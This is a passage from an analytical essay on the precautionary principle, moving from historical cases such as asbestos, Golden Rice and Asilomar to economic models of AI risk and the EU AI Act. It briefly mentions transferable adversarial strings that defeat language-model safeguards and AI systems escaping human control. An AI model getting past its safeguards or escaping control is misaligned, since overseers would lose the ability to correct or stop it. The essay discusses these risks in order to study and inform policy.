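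The comparison has a more basic fault, which is that the people who died in the evacuation would have died whether or not Japan restarted its other reactors. Judging the shutdown would require comparing the deaths from cold with the accidents it might have prevented, and nobody knows how many those were. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) kept the finding about cold weather but dropped the comparison from the abstract. The finding is plausible and useful. It also suggests a remedy, since a government that closes reactors can help poor households pay for heating.

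### Twenty years of Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of going blind. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost by not having the rice from 2002, when breeders had expected it to be ready, until 2012.

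Under a pessimistic forecast, Golden Rice would prevent only about 9% of the damage that vitamin A deficiency does in India. Even on that forecast, India lost about 2 million years of healthy life by going ten years without the rice, or 1.4 million if later years are discounted at 3% a year.

They also worked backwards from the delay to the fear that might explain it. Suppose that a government thinks the rice may have some hidden and irreversible cost. Let *N* be the net benefit of the rice without that cost, *q* the chance that the fear is unfounded, *h* the yearly rate at which the truth is likely to emerge and *μ* the discount rate. In their model, the government should wait if the feared cost is greater than

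*N* × (*μ* + (1 − *q*)*h*) / (*μ* + *h*).

With a net benefit of $2.76 billion, an even chance that the fear is unfounded and an expected wait of ten years, the threshold is about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for a decade. That is 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. These assumptions arguably imply a higher figure. The calculation subtracts the whole of the feared cost if the government acts at once, although that cost has only a 50% chance of being real. Weighting it by that chance would double the threshold.

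The $199 million is only the amount of harm officials would have to fear for the delay to be rational. Wesseler and Zilberman treat it as a measure of the opposition's economic power, but officials who feared nothing and were merely slow would have caused the same delay.

The main criticism is that there was no finished rice to approve. In 2016, the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found that breeders still had trouble making Golden Rice yield as much as the varieties farmers already grew. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, nobody had yet submitted it to the Philippine regulator, and protesters had destroyed only one small test plot out of many. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had also slowed the breeding. Breeders had crossed a single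 insertion of the new genes into local varieties instead of testing several insertions at once, because approval is expensive and covers only one insertion.

Both accounts are probably partly true, and nobody has worked out how much each explains. The 1.4 million life years are therefore an estimate of what India lost by not having Golden Rice, and precaution caused an unknown share of that loss.

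The cause of golden rice's recent delay is clearer in the Philippines. The government approved commercial planting in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024. Bautista's *CA stops GMO production* reports that the judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects. The Rio Declaration uses the same phrase in its weak version of the principle, but the court applied the strong version, a test that few foods could pass. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The Indian figures don't apply to the Philippines, because it had already greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means.

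### A century of warnings about asbestos

Researchers usually have to infer the cost of too much precaution from a model, whereas they can find the harm from too little in hospital records, though often not until decades later. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines 14 hazards, from X-rays to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and considers whether governments could have acted on the first warnings at a lower cost. The agency notes that prevention has tangible, short-term costs and that it is usually clear who bears them, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and come later.

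Asbestos is the agency's best-known case. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope, but the government made no rules in response. By 1918 American and Canadian life insurers were generally refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a British government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 workers it examined, and the next year Britain required dust controls in factories that made asbestos products. The rules did not protect the far larger number of people who would later cut and strip asbestos in shipyards and on building sites.

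In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at an asbestos factory in Rochdale had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company tried to stop him from publishing. Five years later, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that is nearly always fatal. Some of their patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines. British asbestos imports nevertheless peaked in the 1960s and 1970s. Britain banned the two most dangerous kinds in 1985 and the last in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. The cancers take decades to appear, so asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year in Britain.

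A Dutch estimate from 1999 suggests that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims and saved about €19 billion in building work and compensation. Liability did not make up for the lack of regulation. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its debts has for many years paid victims only a small fraction of what their claims are worth.

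Most of the history of asbestos, which people often cite in support of the precautionary principle, is about governments failing to act on a proven danger. The danger was proven after 1930, and certainly after 1955, so in the terms of the German guidelines of 1986, the state's ordinary duty to avert danger already applied. Only the period before 1930 tests what to do about an uncertain threat. Better ventilation would have been a cheap response to Deane's report, while a complete ban in 1898 would have meant giving up excellent fire protection because of a few observations. The case therefore supports early, modest measures and a willingness to tighten them much more than it supports bans based on weak evidence.

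### Deepwater Horizon

Unlike asbestos, which killed slowly and in many workplaces, the Deepwater Horizon disaster began suddenly at a single well. On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas surged up the well, which BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, and exploded on the rig, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also collected royalties from the oil companies, so strict safety rules could reduce that revenue. It had excused the well from a detailed environmental review and accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the wildlife of the Gulf, though none live there. Hours before the explosion, workers misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. No federal rule required that test or explained how to interpret it. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that the regulators had lacked the authority,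 resources and expertise to prevent the disaster.

A 1990 law capped an offshore operator's liability for economic and environmental damage at $75 million, on top of cleanup costs. The cap did not apply to operators who were grossly negligent or broke safety rules, and BP waived it under heavy political pressure. The disaster eventually cost the company more than $65 billion, nearly 900 times the cap.

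The liability cap probably explains little of what went wrong, though it is an obvious thing to blame, like the Price-Anderson limit on what nuclear operators owe. BP could afford to pay the damages, as a small company could not have, and it had good reason to expect that a court would set the cap aside. It still took the risk because the people making decisions about the well, which was late and expensive, did not believe it would blow out. Liability can't deter managers from taking a risk they don't see. A competent regulator might have seen the danger, since the necessary test was simple and other countries had stricter systems.

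### How many alarms were false?

Critics could fairly object that the European Environment Agency's 2001 report contained only cases of failure to act. The editors had asked industry representatives for cases of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for a second volume in 2013. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reports 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation.

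A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases met both conditions.

| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
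| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics ignored other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution created a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most harmful false alarm was about swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One scientific adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, which would have let the government wait for more evidence and still be ready to vaccinate, but the committee never properly discussed this. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a link to a rare nerve disease.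 By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the disease and six deaths.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that people worry too much about false alarms. Their review is a good answer to writers who list acid rain or second-hand smoke among the great scares, but it can't show how often precaution is mistaken. Its cases came mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, so it measures how well those critics chose their examples. Finding regulators' error rate would require following up a random sample of precautionary rules.

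The number of false alarms also depends on the standard of proof. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the list. Later evidence has made some of these cases look more like false alarms and others less. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer. In 2023, the European Union's food safety agency cut its safe limit for bisphenol A, the chemical behind a scare about baby bottles, by a factor of 20,000, though Germany's risk agency disputed the new limit.

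A count of false alarms will miss some mistaken restrictions. If a government forbids a product early enough, nobody uses it and the evidence that it was safe never accumulates. A restriction can also be a mistake even when the danger is real, because the activity may have been worth its risks. Hansen and Tickner put such trade-offs in a separate category, so they would not count Germany's closure of its reactors as a false alarm, however many people the coal smoke killed. Two of their four false alarms were the vaccination campaign and a decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned, neither of which restricted private business.

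### Asilomar

The early rules on genetic engineering are not on Hansen and Tickner's list of false alarms, but they arguably meet the definition. Many scientists nevertheless remember the rules with pride, because the people who raised the alarm were also willing to end it.

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. No government had asked for the pause, and as far as anyone knows, researchers observed it.

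About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that increased with the estimated danger. Experiments that seemed harmless needed little more than ordinary laboratory hygiene. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Researchers were not to attempt the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants in 1976.

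Researchers then tested whether the fear was justified. In one series of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice rarely became infected. Other work showed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a dangerous germ. The institutes relaxed the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s they had exempted most experiments.

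The restrictions slowed some research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, a young company, produced human insulin first by making the gene chemically, a method the rules did not cover. But human insulin reached patients in 1982, so the delay was a few years at most.

Asilomar went well partly because scientists could study the danger on a small scale in sealed laboratories and use what they learned from each experiment in the next. Enforcement was also easy, because most of the laboratories depended on public grants. But the scientists had an interest in continuing their research, and they left biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, was unwilling to leave the matter to them and imposed its own pause in 1976.

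Asilomar shows that researchers will sometimes stop voluntarily when they are few, know one another and expect to start again soon. People often propose it as a model for AI, and in 2017 AI researchers met at the same conference centre to agree on principles for their field. But the leading AI developers don't depend on public grants and have much more money at stake than Berg did.

### Catastrophes that have never happened

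In all these cases, enough people survived to measure the harm. Asbestos killed workers year after year, so Doll could calculate a rate, and engineers eventually sealed BP's well. Nobody can calculate a rate in this way for a catastrophe that would end a civilisation, and the absence of one so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. There has been no nuclear war in the more than 75 years since a second country acquired nuclear weapons. If the risk had been 4% a year throughout, the chance of avoiding one for that long would still have been about 1 in 23.

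The historical record is short, and for human extinction it is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a failure. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow". It mostly affects disasters that would leave no observers, since smaller disasters and near misses still leave traces that people can count.

Successful precautions are hard to count too, for the reason Jonas gave, but not always impossible. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs. In 2009 atmospheric scientists, who understood the chemistry well enough to simulate a world without that agreement, found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. Such a simulation can't show whether a precaution worked if nobody has a tested theory of how the disaster would happen.

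History is a better guide to how institutions behave. A regulator that earns money from an industry will probably be weak, whether that industry is drilling or something new, and a company that controls access to the evidence may try to suppress it. Rules have also been easier to loosen when someone had the job of testing whether the original fear was justified.

Past cases provide more evidence about the harms of precaution than about its benefits. When a government closes power stations or delays a crop, people breathe worse air or go without vitamins, and economists can estimate these losses from ordinary data even if the feared disaster was far-fetched. No such data exist for the benefits of preventing a catastrophe that has never occurred, so a government that relied only on measurements would count those benefits as zero.

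## What would too little or too much regulation of advanced AI cost?

Economists have used models to estimate benefits that can't be measured from past cases. One recent model of advanced AI implies that a government should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while another implies that it should introduce the technology over half a century. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions about what people value and what AI will do for them.

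### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone about 10% richer for good and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore an expected loss of about 6% of annual consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so another year of AI is worth having. But as people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. Once it reaches ten times annual consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and society should switch the AI off.

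How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this by the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar rises when consumption falls by 1%, the same number that mattered in Gollier and colleagues' example of the toxic substance. If the number is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, at a total risk of extinction of about 33%. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because the expected loss would be 12%.

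In Jones's other model, society takes the whole risk of extinction at once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI makes everyone infinitely rich | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

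When the number is above 1, there is a limit to how good a life money can buy. At 2 or 3, even infinite wealth would justify taking only a small risk.

A longer life doesn't lose its value in this way. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also discounts each future year by 1%, so a life is worth about 50 years without AI (1 divided by 2%) and 67 years with it (1 divided by 1.5%). Someone would accept up to a 25% risk of death for this alone, since 75% of 67 is 50. Nearly all of the 29% and 26.5% in the table comes from longer lives rather than growth.

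The strongest economic case against restricting AI is therefore medical. Evidence that AI was lowering death rates would strengthen that case much more than evidence of faster growth. Giving more weight to the future also strengthens it, although people who care about future generations usually want more caution. With almost no discounting and the number at 2, the acceptable risk of a gamble for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen life, but rises to 91% if it does, because so many future people would also live longer.

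These limits apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. Jones acknowledges that society might do better to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* in a post and found that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk. A correction to the post's code in August 2025 showed that a pause was best under some assumptions.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people would disagree and might want a lower limit. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues dispute the benefits, arguing that developing AI in an economy devoted to growth makes social, environmental and existential risks worse.

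### Putting a price on survival

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the development of AI as given. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

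His main example has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. He calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if they care nothing about future generations. The share falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of it. It rises to 29.5% if people also value a future population the size of the present one.

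Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those in which the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

These shares look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In his example, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include only one year of the cost instead of all ten. With the full cost included, spending becomes worthwhile only once the risk reaches roughly 2.5%, though at 5% the best share would still be about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% or 10%.

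This problem doesn't affect his starting point. A rule that lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 a person, or about $3.4 trillion for the United States, and failing to adopt it would be an enormous mistake unless it cost nearly that much. But a rule is worth nothing if it doesn't improve safety, however large the danger. Nobody has measured how far spending or rules reduce the risk.

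In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending to guard against catastrophes. They think democratic governments should rely on this analysis rather than on arguments based on the vast number of future people, which would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

### Fifty years to adopt a technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied disasters that people survive but can't fully undo. For example, schools might find that language models harm learning only after teaching has come to depend on them. In their numerical example, AI has a 20% chance of proving seriously harmful. If it does, the harm appears after 20 years on average, and the damage in each industry is one to five times what the industry is worth. Half of the industries using AI are then unable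 to go back.

Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster is mild evidence that AI is safe. After 20 such years, the chance of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8%. Industries where AI could do little damage should therefore adopt it first, and the most dangerous ones last. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if AI raises it to 3.8%.

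A more productive technology should spread more slowly in this example because the damage grows along with AI's abilities. At the example's interest rate of 4%, a yearly loss that starts at $1 and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about $71. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the present value is $500. The benefits also grow faster, but most of them then come so far in the future that a short delay loses little of their total value.

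The figure of almost 60 years relies on a growth rate just below the interest rate, where small changes have huge effects, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that the result reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than what AI produces, so that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Their case for regulation is stronger than their case for a particular timetable. Firms that bear only part of the damage from AI adopt it too early, and they may adopt the most harmful uses first if those are profitable, as disinformation can be for a social media company. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. If officials don't know enough to set one, the government can still help by keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

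The model assumes that society learns equally fast no matter how little it uses AI. In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Joshua Gans argued instead for running more small experiments, which would reveal harms while people can still limit them, and for making adoption easier to reverse. Small experiments are better suited to products such as school software than to a system that might escape control.

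Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They consider a regulator who doesn't know what a firm has discovered privately or how much of the harm the firm would bear. The regulator can best guard against the worst case by limiting how far the firm may expand the technology by each date and adjusting that limit as evidence comes in. A firm that stays below the limit usually has a reason that is also good for society, such as bad news it has learned privately.

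This limit is an attractive alternative to both a ban and unrestricted development, and the paper proves that the regulator would have no reason to abandon it later. But the regulator still needs an initial estimate of the danger. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out the risk that a developer that respects the limit will fall behind its competitors.

### The people who die waiting

Many people alive now would die if superintelligence were delayed by several decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

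In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would therefore increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is still more than 40. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Those limits, like Jones's, assume that the alternative is to never build advanced AI. When people can instead wait for safety research, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when research makes slow but real progress, because fast progress soon makes the risk acceptable and waiting achieves little when there is hardly any progress.

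In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once people can study the finished system. The best policy is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years, depending on test results, before releasing it widely. This partly supports regulation, because a government would need the power to stop a release.

Bostrom's models probably exaggerate the harm of a short delay. They assume that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life. But only about 0.8% of people die each year (62 million out of eight billion), and those deaths are concentrated among the old. The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save more lives than it loses.

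| Risk if AI launches now | Reduction needed with 2.5% dying each year | Reduction needed with 0.8% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 2.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |

At the actual death rate, a year of moderately successful safety research would be enough. A delay also does less harm if less dangerous AI can deliver much of the medicine. Bostrom accepts this, and considers a case in which other advances soon cut age-related decline by 90%, so that waiting 50 years might make sense. He also notes that new treatments have to go through long clinical trials. Evidence about what holds medicine back would therefore help decide whether to delay. If the main obstacle is trials, postponing the most powerful models would cause fewer deaths than if it is a lack of ideas.

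The ethical objection is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of them so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he agreed that concern for one's children favours waiting longer, but said that concern for one's parents favours a shorter wait. The preface to the online version also warns that he has left out other factors that would matter to an overall judgement. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

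Delay means lost income as well as lost lives. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer in every later year than without the delay, a loss of more than $7 trillion a year for the world economy. If AI added only 0.6 percentage points to growth, the lower of the two figures in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the loss would be about 0.6%. Poor people have the most to lose, because an extra dollar is worth most to them.

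### What have AI rules cost so far?

There are forecasts of what AI rules will cost companies, but apparently no sound measurements. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft that no company had to follow, would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had produced the underlying estimates for the European Commission objected that the centre had misused their figures. They said it had taken the highest costs, which were meant for unprepared firms with high-risk systems, and applied them far more widely.

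There is better evidence from a neighbouring field, data protection. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. These effects are large, but they leave out what users gained in privacy. They are also a poor guide to rules for a handful of frontier developers, for whom paperwork would probably cost little and delay a lot more. A better study would compare similar firms whose models are just above and just below the size at which an AI rule applies, but few firms train models that large.

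Castro and Michael McLaughlin made the general case against precaution in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. They argue that rules based on speculative fears make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which worsens services and makes the economy less competitive. They want governments to encourage innovation and deal with specific harms when necessary, because they think most new technologies do good and carry modest, reversible risks.

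This argument, like Thierer's defence of permissionless innovation, is persuasive for an app that recommends songs but much weaker for an irreversible danger. Extending it to frontier models would require evidence that serious failures will begin small and leave time to respond.

Bronwyn Howell objects to precautionary rules on different grounds in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI*, a 2024 report for the American Enterprise Institute. She argues that conventional safety regulation suits products whose risks engineers can list and manage, but not generative AI, because neither developers nor regulators can foresee how people will use a general-purpose model or with what consequences. A developer could therefore complete every required risk assessment and still miss a serious harm.

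Howell's point is a good reason to distrust long checklists but a weaker reason to leave the models unregulated, since a danger that nobody can list may still be real. Her objection would apply less to measures that don't require a complete list, such as a limit on the speed of expansion. Regulators could test her objection by checking how many serious AI incidents fell into categories that earlier risk assessments had named.

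### Could regulation make AI more dangerous?

Slowing AI down makes it safer only if somebody uses the extra time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable models and doing safety research. The model's figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group imagines developers rushing in 18 months from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of losing control during that period.

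A dangerous model is a threat for as long as it is running, so a slower sprint with no progress in safety adds months of exposure. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that reserves fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that lets researchers use only older models to develop new ones raises it by nearly 17 points.

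The results are very different if safety research works. The laboratory could spend a year only on safety research and then follow its original schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so development would need only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. Even if that research were about 30% less productive than the forecasters' judgements imply, this plan would cut the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years' AI services.

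Gan stresses that all these figures come from judgements rather than data. But they do show that before a government relies on delay, it should measure how much a month of safety research lowers the risk and whether the findings still hold for stronger models.

The year's delay in Gan's example is also roughly the longest a leading country could accept without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months and estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. American opponents of regulation are usually thinking of China. Suppose that an American developer is certain to build a powerful system first and runs a 10% risk of catastrophe, while a Chinese rival would run a 15% risk. A rule that cuts the American risk to 4% makes the world safer unless it gives the rival more than about a 55% chance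 of getting there first. If the rule cuts the American risk only to 9%, a 17% chance is enough for the rule to make the world less safe.

Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against rules that cause long delays and add little safety, but a weak one against rules that work. Both countries can also make this argument at once, each citing the other as its reason to hurry. A treaty might avoid this. In the podcast *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord considers one between the United States and China possible. To settle the matter, we would need to know how large the lead is, how carefully each side tests its models, and whether inspectors could detect a secret training run.

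Developers might also move to countries with laxer rules and sell the same models with less supervision, or none that the original country could influence. People have had the same fear about environmental regulation for decades. A 2017 research review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict environmental rules had moved some trade and jobs abroad, but that the effects were small. Software is easier to move than a steelworks, but data centres and their electricity supply are not. A government can also apply its rules to every firm that sells in its market, wherever the firm builds its models, so moving would make little sense unless the firm was willing to give up those customers. Comparing where firms train their models and hire researchers before and after a rule takes effect would show how many leave.

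Large companies can sometimes benefit from regulation. A company with $10 billion in revenue can easily pay a $5 million compliance bill that would bankrupt one with $8 million in revenue. After the EU's data protection law took effect, Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and that the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Fewer competitors could make AI more expensive and leave the regulator dependent on the firms it supervises.

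The usual way to keep a rule from protecting incumbents is to exempt small developers, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. This works as long as small developers can't build dangerous models, which DeepSeek's cheap training run put in doubt. But having fewer developers would also reduce the chance that one is optimistic enough about the risks to release something dangerous. Counting the firms that enter the market after a rule takes effect would show whether it protects incumbents, and comparing their safety records with those of incumbents would show whether that protection affects safety.

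A government that licenses AI models and monitors data centres gains power over a technology that could help it watch or manipulate its citizens. An agency could, for example, decide which models the opposition may use. The danger is greatest if the state keeps the most capable systems for itself. But leaving these systems unregulated could give similar power to a few company executives, whom voters can't remove. A regulator can test a model without owning or operating it, and a legislature can limit the regulator's powers, let courts review its decisions and set a date for its authority to expire. Opponents of a law should therefore look at the powers it grants and at whether agencies have given up similar emergency powers in the past.

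Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands would weaken society's ability to cope with failures. If most hospitals and banks relied on two or three licensed models, a single flaw could affect them all. Defenders would also have less access to tools for finding weaknesses before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the defences that AI might be used to breach, such as computer security and screening for dangerous biological materials, because these would help regardless of who built the attacking system.

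Those defences are worth having under almost any view of the risk. The argument against restricting the models themselves is less certain, because variety protects people only if different models fail in different ways. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of openly available models often worked on other companies' models too. If shared weaknesses are common, more developers add less resilience than they appear to. Researchers could repeat those attacks on each new generation of models to see whether their weaknesses are becoming more alike, and run trials in which attackers and defenders use the same AI to see which side gains more from open access.

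## How precautionary are the rules that govern advanced AI today?

No major jurisdiction makes a developer prove that a frontier model is safe before training it. Most existing rules require the largest developers to describe their own precautions, test their own models and report some accidents. How precautionary a rule is depends on what triggers it, when it applies (before training, before release or only after harm), who must prove what, and whether a regulator can stop the activity.

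### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model counts as posing a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Systemic risk means, roughly, a danger to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread widely. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to make the case itself. The threshold can identify such models early because developers can estimate before training starts how much computation a model will need.

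According to the European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act, a developer has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building belongs in this class. It also has to test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. But it doesn't need anyone's permission to train or release the model.

Makers of less powerful products will sometimes have to prove more than developers of frontier models, even though their products could do less harm at worst. A company will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling software that ranks job applicants, usually by checking its own product against the legal requirements. An amendment postponed such duties to December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The difference has some justification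 because, unlike recruitment software, a frontier model has no single purpose that engineers can check it against.

Developers of frontier models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign but must still obey the act.

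Signatories to the code decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and they promise not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. Before release, they write a report on the model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The code's recitals endorse the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. The code goes beyond the weak version of the principle because a company needs a positive reason to think the risk is acceptable before it proceeds, but the company also chooses what counts as acceptable.

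Signatories to the code must also name the people inside the company who oversee risks, own them, monitor them and provide assurance about them, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power may matter most in a race, because a safety team can't test much without it.

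The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

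The Commission therefore has to justify stepping in. A "serious and substantiated concern" also sounds harder to establish than the "reasonable grounds for concern" that the Commission thought sufficient in 2000. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and keeps its formal powers for when these are not enough. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

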